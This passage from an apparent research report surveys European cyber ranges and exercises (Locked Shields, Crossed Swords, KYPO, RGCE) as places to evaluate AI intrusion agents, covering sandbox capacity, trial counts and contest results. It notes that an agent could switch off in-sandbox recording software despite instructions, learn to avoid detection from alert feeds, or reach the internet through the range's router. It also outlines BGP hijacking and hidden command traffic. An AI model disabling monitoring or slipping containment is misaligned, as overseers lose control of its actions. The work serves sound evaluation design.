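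| Model | F1 on 2023 data | F1 on 2024 data | Precision on 2024 data | Recall on 2024 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.87% | 18.42% | 12.47% | 35.23% |
| Random forest | 99.76% | 18.41% | 38.86% | 12.06% |

About seven in eight of the neural network's alarms were false, and the random forest missed 88% of the malicious flows. The random forest was 97.25% accurate only because so little of the 2024 traffic was malicious. A program that labeled every flow benign would have been about 97.4% accurate.

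Leoste attributes the collapse mainly to changes in the network and the attacks between 2023 and 2024. But the two datasets also label attacks from compromised machines differently, so some of the collapse may have come from the models applying the 2023 rule to data labelled under the 2024 one.

A detector trained on one exercise would be an unreliable opponent for an AI intrusion agent on a different network. The Locked Shields recordings cannot test such an agent directly, because a recorded network does not respond to an attack. Dijk and colleagues also point out that real attackers are subtler than those in an exercise and have a wider range of strategies.

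### AI plans against human plans

Sarjakivi and Moilanen (2026), in *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, studied a different part of the defence, the plan that a team's leaders write before the fighting starts. Locked Shields 2025 suited this because all 17 blue teams received the same scenario, rules of engagement and operations order. The researchers, from the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, gave AI agents the same planning task. Sarjakivi led the Finnish team that won Locked Shields in 2022.

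The researchers built five agents of increasing complexity. The first had a simple prompt and the second a more careful one. The third could also search a store of documents, and the fourth had selected background material placed directly in its instructions. The fifth added a "wargamer" tool that criticised the plan so that the agent could improve it. Each agent ran on three models: GPT-5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1-0528. They ran every combination three times and kept the most complete and coherent plan from each, which left 15 plans to assess.

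Three people who had led national blue teams graded the plans from 1 to 10. They also judged whether each plan was executable and whether its priorities and staffing were reasonable. The fourth agent did best, scoring 7 out of 10 overall and 80% for executability. With GPT-5 it scored 100% for its choice of what to defend. All the other agents invented some of the systems they were supposed to protect or left some out.

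Added complexity did not always help. When the fifth agent revised the fourth agent's plan, it focused on technical details, some of them invented, and lost the complete list of systems to defend. The researchers suspect that the added material overwhelmed it.

The agents did worst on staffing, proposing teams about 85% smaller than the 2025 average. Sarjakivi and Moilanen suggest that the models had learned from older descriptions of the exercise, whose teams have grown more than tenfold in ten years. A smaller team isn't necessarily a mistake, but the strongest human teams were only 23% below the average size. Over 93% of the agents' plans also had a flat structure, whereas more than 81% of the real teams put a layer of operations leaders between the commander and the squads.

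The study compares humans and AI less directly than its design suggests. The human plans were not available, so the researchers reconstructed the main decisions from the teams' after-action reports. The experts graded only the AI plans, so it is unclear whether 7 out of 10 is better or worse than a typical team would score. Keeping the best of three attempts also makes the agents look better, particularly as the researchers found large differences between runs. No team carried out any of the plans.

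One result relevant to closed ranges is that the open-weight gpt-oss-120b was one of the two best models, along with GPT-5. The researchers say that all the software for an agent using such a model fits on one computer, which could sit on an isolated network.

### Where is the AI red team?

All of this published work concerns defence. Dijk and colleagues explicitly excluded red-team automation from their paper. Locked Shields uses automated attack tools alongside human attackers, but Tammsoo does not describe the tools as agents that plan break-ins by themselves. CCDCOE says AI features in "key components of the exercise" but does not name those components, so an unpublished experiment on the attacking side is possible.

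The Partners' Run offers places to blue teams, so an AI intrusion agent has no obvious way to take part. Adding one to the red team would also raise a fairness problem, because the organisers compare teams by their scores, and an agent that found a different route into each network would make some teams' work harder than others'.

The closest thing to an AI red team is being developed outside Locked Shields, on the range of CybExer, the Estonian company that leads the AI work in CITADEL. In May 2025 armasuisse began a research partnership with CybExer. CybExer's *Advancing AI-Driven Cyber Defence with armasuisse's Cyber-Defence Campus* describes a follow-on project, under way since October 2025, to build an adversary that probes a network and changes tactics as the defenders respond. CR14 is a partner, and the state agency Enterprise Estonia is paying 494,200 euros of the budget of just over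 700,000 euros.

CybExer acknowledges that it is hard to make such an adversary truly adaptive and to judge whether the attempt has succeeded. Under their research partnership, CybExer and armasuisse have agreed to publish their results and systems jointly, as far as secrecy and intellectual property rights allow. CybExer has given no performance figures for the AI attacker, which it says is still in development.

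## How does NATO train its attackers at Crossed Swords?

Crossed Swords trains attackers, while Locked Shields, CCDCOE's other big technical exercise, recruits defenders. Bernhards Blumbergs of CERT.LV, Latvia's computer emergency team, created Crossed Swords in 2014. Cowan (2019) reported in *UGVs join Crossed Swords cyber exercise* that the specialists who train there go on to form the red team at Locked Shields.

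The fullest public account is a 2019 conference paper by Blumbergs, Ottis and Vaarandi, *Crossed Swords*. They found no earlier research on how to design an exercise for attackers. In most exercises the red team is there to give the defenders practice, and nobody checks whether the attackers have learned anything. Blumbergs was the technical director of Crossed Swords, so the paper's favourable view of the exercise comes from one of its organisers.

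### Who attacks and who defends

Crossed Swords uses the same fictional countries as Locked Shields, but its trainees are Berylia's own attackers. They respond to an attack by tracing it to its origin, collecting evidence, breaking into the adversary's network and stopping the attack there.

In the 2019 design, a blue team of at most four people faced about fifty trainees. The blue team members all had experience of attacking and worked under the direct control of the white team. They also played the adversary's office staff. When trainees sent one of these imaginary employees a deceptive message, a blue team member decided whether it was convincing enough for the employee to fall for it.

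The organisers also helped the attackers. Each sub-team had a liaison from the white team, who could give a hint if the trainees were wasting time on a decoy or straying too far from the scenario. A strategic adviser did the same for the commander. But Rain Ottis, who headed exercise control in early 2020, said that participants had "a licence to fail", according to CERT.LV's *Exercise Crossed Swords reached new levels of multinational and interdisciplinary cooperation* (2020).

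By 2019 the red team had achieved all its objectives only once, in at most five exercises by CCDCOE's count. The organisers set more technical tasks than anyone could finish in the time so that the commander would have to choose between targets. A partial result is therefore weak evidence of poor skill.

### Five sub-teams and a bunker door

The trainees work in five sub-teams of six to ten people, a size the organisers settled on over several years. One sub-team deceives users to gain initial access, a second attacks network services and specialised equipment, and a third attacks web applications. A fourth recovers data from captured devices. The fifth consists of soldiers and police officers, who carry out raids and surveillance. Blumbergs and colleagues divided the teams by speciality rather than by phase of the operation so that nobody sits idle.

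A commander leads the operation through a small group that includes an intelligence officer and an officer responsible for keeping the team hidden. Lawyers advise at every level. They might have to decide, for instance, whether Berylia may strike back at an attacker who routed the attack through a neutral country.

In 2019 the game network had about 200 virtual machines and ran on the NATO Cyber Range, using the commercial hypervisor VMware ESXi. Few details of the range's software are public, and CR14 may have replaced ESXi since. The organisers also connected physical equipment, including a bunker door, an alarm system, railway controls, drones and unmanned ground vehicles. Trainees who have similar equipment at work usually can't practise on it, because it is in use.

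In his doctoral thesis, *Specialized Cyber Red Team Responsive Computer Network Operations* (Blumbergs, 2019), Blumbergs explains that some of the industrial targets contained real weaknesses he had discovered and reported to the manufacturers. Using real weaknesses makes the exercise realistic for people, but it would complicate a test of an AI agent. Blumbergs published the research, so a language model's training data may have included those weaknesses, and testers could not easily tell whether the model had found one independently.

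The exercise first combined hacking with a physical operation in 2017, according to Defense Daily's *European Cyber Center Conducts Exercise With First Cyber-Kinetic Engagement* (2017). The organisers design the tasks so that no sub-team can complete them alone. In the second 2020 exercise, military police seized devices and passed them to the forensics sub-team, which sent its findings to the commander. CCDCOE's *Cyber defence training continues as exercise Crossed Swords is executed remotely* (2020) describes three phases: choosing targets, establishing lasting access, and causing as much disruption as possible. CCDCOE ran that exercise from CR14 in Tallinn, with most people taking part remotely.

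### From 100 participants to 250

Crossed Swords had just over 100 participants from 21 countries in January 2019. *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) reports that the latest exercise, from 2 to 6 November 2026, had more than 250 from over 40 countries. The network also grew, from about 200 virtual machines in 2019 to more than 300 in late 2020, and Allied Command Transformation later put it at 400 systems. The exercise is still small next to Locked Shields, which makes it easier for the organisers to test unproven technology.

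Crossed Swords has also become less purely offensive. The 2025 exercise had two cyber headquarters, special forces, investigators who hunted for intruders, and attack units made up of "volunteers", according to *Exercise Crossed Swords*, a set of slides by the exercise's directors, Dall and Hladky. Private companies helped to plan the response for the first time, according to mnemonic, a security company that took part. The defence may therefore no longer work as it did in 2019, when the blue team had four people.

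The exercise first used AI in 2025, as a planning aid. The organisers installed openly available language models on their own server, which had limited computing power, and gave the models the scenario and NATO's planning doctrine. The trainees planned an operation without AI and then with it. Dall and Hladky report that the models produced in seconds what would have taken people hours, but that experts still had to check the output for errors and gaps.

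The slides include no grades for the plans, so the only reported gain is speed. The trainees had also worked through the planning once before they used the models, which would have made it easier to write good prompts and spot mistakes.

In 2026 the exercise turned to AI agents and a commercial supplier, OpenAI. Participants built, deployed and evaluated agents for cyber operations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted security professionals, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026). Kovacs's *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (2026) places Daybreak in the offensive part of the training. Zorz's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026) reports that the organisers stressed keeping humans in charge.

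Neither Fox and Lion nor Zorz says whether the agents broke into machines themselves or helped people do so, and neither gives results. Both articles draw on OpenAI's post *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. In it, OpenAI presents Daybreak as a tool for defenders, although the exercise is for attackers.

The change of supplier matters to anyone who wants to test an agent in Tallinn. The 2025 models ran on the organisers' own server, but OpenAI's most capable models are hosted remotely. If the 2026 agents used those models, CCDCOE has already accepted remote hosting, at least for an unclassified exercise, and an outside laboratory would most likely need the same arrangement.

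### What Frankenstack shows an attacker

Attackers often don't know how many traces they leave. CCDCOE's *New Research on Red-Teaming Technical Capabilities and Cyber Defence Exercises* quotes CCDCOE researcher Markus Kont, who explains that red team members are rarely experts in the tools defenders use to spot them. For Crossed Swords 2017, Kont and others built a system that shows trainees their own traces while they work. *Frankenstack* (Kont, Pihelgas and colleagues, 2017) introduced the system, which a separate yellow team operates during the exercise.

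Frankenstack collects four kinds of evidence:

- a copy of the network traffic;
- summaries of that traffic from the routers;
- logs and performance readings from the machines;
- alarms from decoys, which are fake systems that exist only to attract intruders.

The system turns all of this into lines of text so that software can search them together for signs of an attack, then displays the resulting alerts by priority. For example, if a trainee probes a whole network too quickly, the routers record one machine contacting hundreds of others within seconds, and an alert appears on a screen in the exercise room. The trainee can then slow down or switch to a quieter method before trying the next network.

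The organisers evaluated Frankenstack in 2017 with interviews and an online survey. Most trainees preferred the four large screens in the room and looked at them about every 45 minutes. Some also opened the dashboards on their own computers when they tried a new line of attack. Most found the list of prioritised alerts the most useful part. A majority strongly agreed that the feedback helped them learn, was accurate and arrived quickly enough. Most agreed that they had learned how defenders could detect them and had tried to be stealthier.

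The study also found that whether the tools improved learning depended on how trainees used them. The tools were hard to use for people who were under time pressure and had never seen them before, and the displays could be distracting.

These are opinions, and a trainee who says they tried to be quieter may have left just as many traces. To measure stealth, the organisers would have had to count alerts before and after the trainees saw the screens, or compare a team that had the screens with one that did not. In their 2019 paper, Blumbergs and colleagues still listed the exercise's effect on learning as future work. The paper summarises the survey without giving numbers of respondents, but Blumbergs's thesis has an appendix of survey results.

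CCDCOE has released Frankenstack's source code under a permissive licence, so any laboratory can install it on its own range. A second paper, also titled *Frankenstack* (Pihelgas and Kont, 2021), covers its technical architecture.

### Putting an AI attacker in the trainees' place

An evaluator would first want to know how well people do on the same task. Crossed Swords brings skilled attackers from dozens of countries to one network every year, and Frankenstack captures the traffic and logs they generate. The public record is much thinner, with the single complete success and general remarks about partial ones, but apparently no times, results for individual objectives or counterpart to the LSPR recordings from Locked Shields.

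Even full records of the human teams would be hard to compare with an agent's. The teams received hints, and a blue team member's judgement sometimes decided whether an attack worked. A fair comparison would need the same scenario for both, a log of every hint, and a fixed rule for when a simulated employee opens a message. The scenario also changes from year to year, so results from different years could not be combined into one baseline.

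Stealth testing is easier to reproduce because the software is public. A laboratory could run an agent against a copy of a network, count the alerts it sets off and compare that number with the objectives it reached. The count would depend heavily on the detection rules, and an agent that sets off no alerts may simply have done something the rules don't cover. If no liaison is steering the attacker away from them, decoys give clearer evidence, since ordinary users have no reason to touch them. CCDCOE does not appear to have published alert counts for its human teams, so a laboratory would have to produce its own human scores for comparison.

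The evaluator would also have to decide whether to show the agent the alerts. Real intruders seldom see them, so a test of stealth should hide them. But Frankenstack reduces everything to text, so the alerts would be easy to feed to a language model, which could read them continuously rather than every 45 minutes. Running the agent with and without the feed would show whether it can learn to avoid detection, a comparison missing from the 2017 evaluation.

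Cooperation with people outside the network is the least developed of these measures. Crossed Swords could test whether an agent asks soldiers for a device at the right time, clearly specifies which one it needs, and makes good use of the data when it arrives hours later. The published material describes the chain of command and how the sub-teams pass evidence to each other, but it doesn't describe a score for how well they do it. Using real soldiers would also make the test too expensive to repeat many times. An evaluator could replace them with a script that delivers the same data after a set delay, but this would remove the misunderstandings and failed raids that make cooperation hard.

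The 2025 exercise included a digital version of the Red Cross emblem, which marks computer systems that attackers must leave alone in wartime. An evaluator could also test an AI agent by placing marked systems on its easiest route and recording whether it goes around them.

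## What does it take to run the Czech KYPO platform yourself?

KYPO is a cyber range that anyone can download. Masaryk University in Brno built it with Czech state funding, and a laboratory with one suitable server can run a copy without asking permission. This avoids the main obstacle at the Estonian ranges, which is getting access. The laboratory has to supply the hardware, the skill to run a private cloud, and targets for the agent to attack.

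### From a ministry project to CyberRangeCZ

KYPO is short for the Czech term for "cybernetic polygon", a polygon being a military training ground. According to Masaryk University's *10th anniversary of the KYPO Cyber Range Platform* (2023), the university's security team took the idea to the Czech National Cyber and Information Security Agency (NÚKIB), and the Interior Ministry funded it as a research project from 2013. In 2015 the platform hosted Cyber Czech, the country's first technical cyber exercise. *KYPO Cyber Range*, by Vykopal, Ošlejšek and colleagues, reports that by 2017 the team had used it for six runs of a defence exercise with 50 participants. The university owns KYPO, so it is national mainly in the sense that the state paid for it and a state agency used it.

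The university released the code in November 2020 through CONCORDIA, an EU-funded cybersecurity research project. CONCORDIA (2020) announced that the software carried the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice.

Active development of KYPO has since ended. The last version in Masaryk University's release list is 24.08, from September 2024. The university's *KYPO Cyber Range Platform* page still provides the code and documentation but directs users to CyberRangeCZ, an enhanced successor that remains compatible. Readers of older documents may confuse the two, because in 2023 "CyberRangecz" was only a brand for the university's training services, which ran on KYPO.

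The successor's developers publish parts of CyberRangeCZ separately, so a component's version number does not identify a release of the whole platform. *CyberRange Topology definition*, which defines the format for describing a network, has reached version 2.0.0, and *Openstack cloud driver* is at 1.0.4. According to Masaryk's notice, KYPO's own code remains open-source, but the notice does not include the licence terms for CyberRangeCZ. A laboratory that plans to modify the successor should first read the licence in each of its repositories.

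Long-term funding is uncertain too. In 2023 Masaryk University was looking into a foundation to govern the platform and pay for its development, and it hoped that EU bodies would adopt the software. More recent public money has come through projects. The European Commission's *CIH II* entry lists CyberRangeCZ among the infrastructure of a Brno hub that helps companies and public bodies manage cyber risks related to AI. According to Brno University of Technology, the project runs from May 2026 to April 2029 and is funded by the EU's Digital Europe Programme and other public sources. Masaryk also belongs to the CITADEL Range consortium that CR14 coordinates. Both projects give Masaryk reasons to keep CyberRangeCZ working, but neither commits it to maintaining the public code.

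The successor is still the better starting point for testing an attacking agent. KYPO's June 2024 release fixed security problems in the trainee role, which an agent would probably have, but KYPO users can no longer count on fixes for similar problems found later.

### From a text file to running machines

A KYPO scenario begins as a folder of text files. The central one, topology.yml, lists the hosts, routers and networks and gives each machine its address. The designer also specifies each machine's disk image, such as a standard Linux system, and its "flavor", OpenStack's word for a preset amount of processing power, memory and disk.

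Masaryk University's *KYPO Cyber Range Platform Topology Definition* (2020) is a small published example with two hosts, two routers and two networks. One host runs without appearing on the map that users see, and users cannot connect to the hosts on one of the networks. The designer can choose both options, which suit an agent test because finding the target is part of a real intrusion.

The rest of the folder contains instructions for Ansible, an open-source configuration tool. The designer describes the setup they want, such as a particular program and user account on a particular machine, and Ansible creates it. The designer then stores the folder in a Git repository, which keeps every past version, so a tester can record exactly which version of a scenario an agent faced and another laboratory can load the same one.

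Next, an organiser creates a pool, a group of sandboxes that share one definition. According to Masaryk University's *Sandboxes Overview*, KYPO builds each sandbox in three phases:

1. It creates the virtual machines in OpenStack.
2. It connects the machines to each other and distributes the login keys.
3. It runs the designer's Ansible instructions.

Human trainees also need a training definition, a file that holds the tasks, hints and questions. The organiser combines it with a pool, and KYPO issues an access token. Slides by Vykopal et al. (2021), *Scalable Learning Environments for Teaching Cybersecurity Hands-on*, show the trainee logging in to a web portal and entering the token to start. An agent could skip the portal. According to Masaryk University's *Installation Guide Overview*, every installation includes a proxy server used only for command-line access to the sandboxes over SSH,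 the usual protocol for remote logins.

Ansible instructions often download software while the sandbox is being built, so two sandboxes built a month apart from the same files can contain different program versions, which makes test results harder to compare. Testers who need identical starting conditions can avoid this by installing the software in the disk image beforehand. Masaryk University's KYPO documentation recommends Packer, an open-source tool, for making such images.

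### What replaced the 2017 design

Vykopal and colleagues described a platform with five components, of which only the infrastructure driver sent commands to the underlying cloud. This meant the developers could change clouds without rewriting the other components. In 2017 the cloud was OpenNebula, and a version for OpenStack was under development. The university's later release notes show which services do the same jobs today, although matching them to the old components takes some judgement.

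| 2017 component | Its job | What does the job now |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure management driver | Controls the cloud | An OpenStack driver, with OpenTofu to create the machines |
| Sandbox management | Builds and controls sandboxes | The sandbox service, with Ansible |
| Sandbox data store | Holds addresses, routes and machine details | Apparently the sandbox service |
| Monitoring management | Collects traffic and machine data | A service that stores commands and training events, plus network monitoring |
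| Platform management portal | Gives users a web interface | A new web front end, with separate services for training, users and answers |

The platform has more parts than the table shows. In *How we migrated from Ansible docker compose to Helm Kubernetes*, KYPO developer tom_sapak (2022) counted ten small services and up to eight supporting ones, which made installation complex. The team therefore moved them to Kubernetes, software that keeps many services running together. In June 2024 it also replaced Terraform, which creates cloud machines from text files, with the open-source alternative OpenTofu because of Terraform's licensing.

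In 2017, the organisers wanted to install recording software on the machines to track progress, but participants could switch it off. Vykopal and colleagues saw that organisers would have to tell participants not to touch it, which breaks the illusion of a real network. The problem matters more with an AI agent, which can switch off the software once it has full control of a machine, even if its instructions forbid it. Recording traffic from outside the machine is safer, but captures much less of what the agent does on it.

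Other features help an evaluator. Since the end of 2022, instructors have been able to see a timeline of the commands each trainee types. The platform can also store a different correct answer for each sandbox, which the developers seem to have intended to catch trainees who copy from each other. This would also catch an agent that repeats an answer from its training data, since that answer would be wrong in its own sandbox.

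### Thirty sandboxes on one server

Masaryk University's minimum for production use is one server with 16 processor cores, 128 GB of memory and 2 TB of disk, plus a small virtual machine for the platform itself. The server must run OpenStack, and the university's *kypo-crp-tf-deployment* supports only the releases from Train to Yoga, though newer ones may work. Yoga came out in 2022, which is another reason to check what KYPO's successor supports before buying anything.

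Masaryk University's *kypo-lite* is a smaller version for trying out the platform. It runs OpenStack and KYPO inside a single virtual machine with 48 GB of memory and 250 GB of disk. The university's manual, *How to design your hands-on cybersecurity training in KYPO CRP*, says setup takes four commands and 40 minutes. But virtual machines run slowly inside other virtual machines, and the manual warns that this version cannot host several participants, so it is better for writing a scenario than for running many trials of one.

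The Royal Military Academy in Belgium, another CITADEL partner, has published a useful test of the full platform. On 21 November 2025 its cybersecurity laboratory, Cylab, ran KYPO on one server with 56 processor threads, 251 GB of memory and 1.7 TB of disk. Bokri (2025), in *A Practical Evaluation of KYPO Cyber Range Capacity and Resource Constraints*, describes a small guided exercise with one student machine and one vulnerable server. Each sandbox needed four virtual machines:

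| Machine | Memory | Virtual processors | Disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student machine | 0.5 GB | 1 | 8 GB |
| Vulnerable server | 1 GB | 1 | 8 GB |
| Router | 0.5 GB | 1 | 8 GB |
| Management machine | 2 GB | 1 | 17 GB |
| **One sandbox** | **4 GB** | **4** | **41 GB** |

KYPO adds the management machine, which is not in the scenario's topology file, to reach and configure the other machines. In a scenario this small, the management machine uses half the memory and two-fifths of the disk, but those shares would shrink in a larger network.

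Cylab created 30 sandboxes before the server ran out of room. Some of Bokri's totals do not match the figures for one sandbox. He gives 90 virtual processors, but 30 sandboxes with 4 each would use 120; perhaps he left out the management machines. He also gives 1,312 GB of disk, but 30 sandboxes at 41 GB each would use 1,230 GB, and 1,312 GB is the amount for 32. His total of 120 GB of memory is correct.

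| Resource | On the server | Needed by 30 sandboxes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 251 GB | 120 GB | 48% |
| Processors | 56 threads | 120 virtual processors | 214% |
| Disk | 1,700 GB | 1,230 GB | 72% |

Disk space still limited the server to 30 sandboxes. Four supporting machines and a stock of operating system images took up the remaining 470 GB or so. The server exceeded Masaryk's recommendations for memory and processors but had less than the recommended 2 TB of disk. With more disks, memory would become the limit at somewhere under 62 sandboxes, since 62 sandboxes alone would use 248 GB.

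The high processor figure isn't necessarily a problem, because several virtual processors can share one thread as long as most of them are idle, and in this test they probably were. The private connection that participants used to reach the range had carried only 149 KiB of data when Bokri measured it. He reports that the platform remained stable, which is good evidence that one server can hold 30 small sandboxes but much weaker evidence that it can run 30 busy ones.

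### How many agent trials in a day?

Suppose a tester gives an agent one hour in a fresh sandbox, then deletes the sandbox and builds a new one. If S sandboxes run at once and each rebuild takes r hours, the server completes S × 24 / (1 + r) trials a day. Bokri does not give a rebuild time, so r is a guess.

If rebuilds were instant, 30 sandboxes could complete 720 one-hour runs a day. A rebuild time of 15 minutes would reduce that to 576, half an hour to 480, and an hour to 360. Half an hour is a reasonable planning figure, though rebuilding all 30 sandboxes together could take longer because it would mean starting 120 virtual machines at once. With a second set of disks and enough memory, the operator could prepare the next batch while the current one was running and get closer to 720.

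The result also depends on how much load the agents put on the server, which is small if they spend most of their hour waiting for a language model to reply. An agent that constantly scans networks or guesses passwords might keep all four virtual processors busy. The 56 threads could then serve only 14 sandboxes at full speed, and the daily total with half-hour rebuilds would fall to 224.

With 480 trials of a scenario this small, a tester could run ten agents 48 times each. If an agent succeeded half the time, the standard error of its success rate would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 48), or about 7 percentage points. A day of trials would be enough to detect large differences between agents, but smaller ones would take several more days.

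A server can run fewer trials on larger networks. A Locked Shields team defends about 140 hosts. If each host took only the 8 GB of disk and 1 GB of memory that Cylab gave its vulnerable server, one copy of the network would fill over 1,100 GB of disk. The Belgian server could hold one copy at a time. That allows 16 one-hour trials a day if rebuilds take half an hour, but probably fewer, because 140 machines take longer to build than four. Real office computers running Windows would need several times the memory and disk.

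These figures exclude the language model. A tester would need separate hardware for an open-weight model, or a tightly controlled connection out of the range for a hosted one. That connection needs care because KYPO's installation requires an OpenStack router with internet access. *Automation of Cyber Range Federation Using KYPO CRP* (Snellings, 2023), a thesis written with Cylab, maps the route between a sandbox and the internet, which Snellings needed to link separate KYPO ranges over an encrypted connection. An operator running an attacking agent inside the range should assume that the route is open until a test shows otherwise.

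### AICA Challenge I

Masaryk University invited autonomous attackers to compete in AICA (Autonomous Intelligent Cybersecurity Agent) Challenge I, which ran from 18 August to 24 October 2025 but did not use KYPO. Its *Welcome to AICA Challenge I* asked for agents that could explore a network, find weaknesses, avoid detection and reach their goals without human help. Entrants could use a large language model, another kind of AI or hand-written rules. The prizes were 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 euros, plus a T-shirt for anyone whose simple rules beat the AI entries. According to the university's *Highlights*, almost anyone could join, but the organisers would not pay prize money to people from countries under sanctions or considered a security risk.

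The five scenarios were simulated on a framework called CYST, so a good score shows that an agent can plan and choose moves, but not that it can break into a working computer. *Funkční vzorek platformy pro testování autonomních kyberbezpečnostních systémů* (Drašar, Ruman and Sadlek, 2025) records the software, its documentation and a running copy as a research output of the university.

The table gives each entrant's best result on Masaryk University's *Scoreboard*, where higher is better. The organisers' own entry was a heuristic agent, which follows fixed rules.

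| Scenario | Organisers | Jiří Rája | LABSIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | 50.09 | 44.52 | 44.08 |
| 2. Basic, version 2 | 57.97 | – | 18.37 |
| 3. Defended network, version 1 | −419.84 | – | −453.28 |
| 4. Complex network | 67.62 | – | – |
| 5. Defended network, version 2 | −4,113.81 | – | – |

LABSIN's entry was called "llm-agent", so it presumably used a large language model. Rája named his "ifus-elsus", apparently a joke about if-else rules. Only the organisers have scores in the last two scenarios.

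The organisers' rules came first in every scenario, but this is a weak comparison between rules and language models. The organisers knew their own scenarios, and only one other team seems to have entered a language model. Scores also varied from run to run. In the third scenario, the organisers' three best results ranged from −484.71 to −419.84, and LABSIN's single listed result fell inside that range. LABSIN improved from 1.45 to 18.37 in the second scenario within nine days, which suggests it was still developing its agent when the contest ended. The models date from autumn 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

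The clearest pattern is that the organisers' agent had positive scores on all three undefended networks and large negative ones on both defended networks. The organisers call the scores illustrative, and scores from different scenarios may not share a scale, so the size of the drop means little. Still, the drop suggests that an agent's results on a static range, where nobody responds to the attack, may not predict well how it would do against active defenders.

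### What the download lacks

KYPO comes with very few scenarios, so a laboratory that installs it has to write or obtain most of its own. Masaryk University provides disk images, a demonstration training and guides for writing more, but the software does not include the exercises that the university ran with NÚKIB. CONCORDIA acknowledged when it released the platform that content is the most important part of a range. The formats are open, so laboratories can share what they write, and in 2023 the university's goal was to set up a marketplace where users could download scenarios from within the platform.

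The available content would also lean towards office networks. *A Modular Cyber Range Platform for Smart Energy Systems* (2026) describes KYPO as focused heavily on ordinary IT and finds that open-source ranges typically lack built-in support for industrial control systems. The paper presents a rival platform with that support, so it is not a neutral source, but the point is fair. KYPO's 2017 design did allow physical devices to be connected to a sandbox over an encrypted link, using a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. A tester who wanted an agent to attack a power plant's controllers would still have to obtain or emulate them.

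Active defenders are missing as well. In 2017 Vykopal and colleagues described exercises in which one attacking team fought several defending teams, each in its own sandbox. According to CONCORDIA's *KYPO Cyber Range Platform* page, the open-source release would focus on teaching and training, and support for defence exercises would wait until enough users asked for it. A downloaded copy is therefore a static range unless the laboratory adds people or defensive software. The laboratory can't use the defenders from AICA's third and fifth scenarios, because they exist only inside the simulator.

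Running KYPO also takes skilled staff. *CTF as a Service* (2026), which proposes a lighter platform for hacking competitions, describes ranges like KYPO as complex and demanding in both hardware and specialist knowledge. Bokri's account supports this. Cylab had to install OpenStack in containers, prepare the disk images, set up Kubernetes and the KYPO services, and build a private network for outside partners before the first trainee could log in. Masaryk's manual tells trainers to have technical support ready during a session. An agent test can run all night, so someone would also have to watch overnight for failed builds and unexpected agent behavior.

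Masaryk University offers to install the platform for other institutions for a fee and also sells time on its own KYPO server. A laboratory without OpenStack experience could start on that server, but the university designed the service for training people. The laboratory would need the university's explicit agreement before running an attacking agent there, including on who may stop the agent.

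## How does Finland's RGCE imitate the internet?

RGCE (Realistic Global Cyber Environment), a range at Jamk University of Applied Sciences in Jyväskylä, Finland, surrounds its target networks with a copy of the internet. A KYPO sandbox, by contrast, contains only the machines and networks that its designer describes. JYVSECTEC, Jamk's cybersecurity research and training centre, runs RGCE. Tiedejatutkimus.fi's *RGCE Cyber Arena*, an entry in Finland's register of research infrastructure, dates the range to 2011 and describes it as an isolated private cloud.

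Jamk's *CyberSec4Europe, Flagship 1 Cyber Security Exercise, 1/2021* reports that the range has over 6,000 virtual machines, which replicate the internet and various organisations. By comparison, the 30 KYPO sandboxes that Cylab fitted on one server needed 120 virtual machines. Jamk calls its internet "simulated", which is accurate for the users, but most of it is emulated in the stricter sense, because real attacks and malware work on it.

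### Why an attacker needs an internet

After taking over an office computer, an attacker has to send it commands and collect the stolen data, often through a server that belongs to neither the attacker nor the victim. A common method is to make the computer contact this server at intervals and disguise the traffic as ordinary web browsing. If a range has no other outside traffic, a defender can spot these connections at once. Karjalainen and Kokkonen (2020), in *Comprehensive cyber arena; the next generation cyber range*, argue that a range should generate everyday traffic partly so that attackers can hide such connections in it.

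Attackers also use public services that the victim trusts. Vatanen's (2015) Jamk master's thesis, *Requirements for technical environment of cyber security exercises*, cites research by the security company F-Secure on malware that could take its instructions through Twitter. A company that blocks unknown servers may well allow Twitter. Other attackers infect a website that the victim's staff visit, or an advertisement on it.

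Attackers can also go through internet providers. Traffic between a company's offices often crosses networks the company does not control. An attacker who diverts the traffic on those networks never touches the company's own machines, so the company's sensors may record nothing unusual.

According to a source that Karjalainen and Kokkonen quote, many ranges leave out internet services because these services add so much complexity. Some ranges model a single organisation, others model several organisations that depend on each other, and others model the internet and its cloud services. Karjalainen and Kokkonen, both at Jamk, propose the name "cyber arena" for a platform that combines all of these, and would keep "cyber range" for narrower ones. Jamk uses both names for RGCE.

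The paper's case for copying the internet rests on the learning theory that people learn best in settings like those where they will use their skills. The paper reports no experiment comparing training with and without a copied internet. The same argument appears in Karjalainen's 2021 doctoral dissertation, *Pedagogical Basis of Live Cybersecurity Exercises*, which measured learning on RGCE. Students rated their own knowledge higher after two exercises, but the samples were small and neither exercise had a comparison group on a simpler range.

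### From internet providers to simulated users

JYVSECTEC commissioned Vatanen's thesis, which lists 35 requirements for an exercise environment. He drew them from published research and his own experience of running exercises. They show the centre's thinking about the design in 2015, but they are not an inventory of what RGCE contains today. Jamk's public descriptions confirm the main parts, such as the copied internet, the organisations and the centrally controlled users, in less detail.

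The lowest layer consists of internet providers. The real internet is made up of separately run networks called autonomous systems, each with its own number. Their routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to neighbouring routers which blocks of addresses they can reach. Vatanen asks for several providers with their real numbers and public addresses, connected by routers that follow the BGP standard. An isolated range can reuse a real company's addresses because its traffic never mixes with that company's.

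With real BGP routers, an attacker can divert traffic much as on the internet. Suppose one provider announces a company's block of addresses, and an attacker who controls a router at another provider announces a smaller block inside it. Routers choose the route for the smaller block, so they send the traffic for those addresses to the attacker unless they filter out the false announcement. The attacker reads or alters the traffic and forwards it to the company, which may notice only a slight delay.

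The next layer turns names into addresses. A computer looking up a website first queries a root server, which refers it to the server for an ending such as .fi, which refers it to the organisation's own server. Vatanen wants the same hierarchy on the range, spread over several providers, with digital signatures on at least some of the answers. He also wants a shared time source, because investigators would otherwise struggle to line up logs from different machines.

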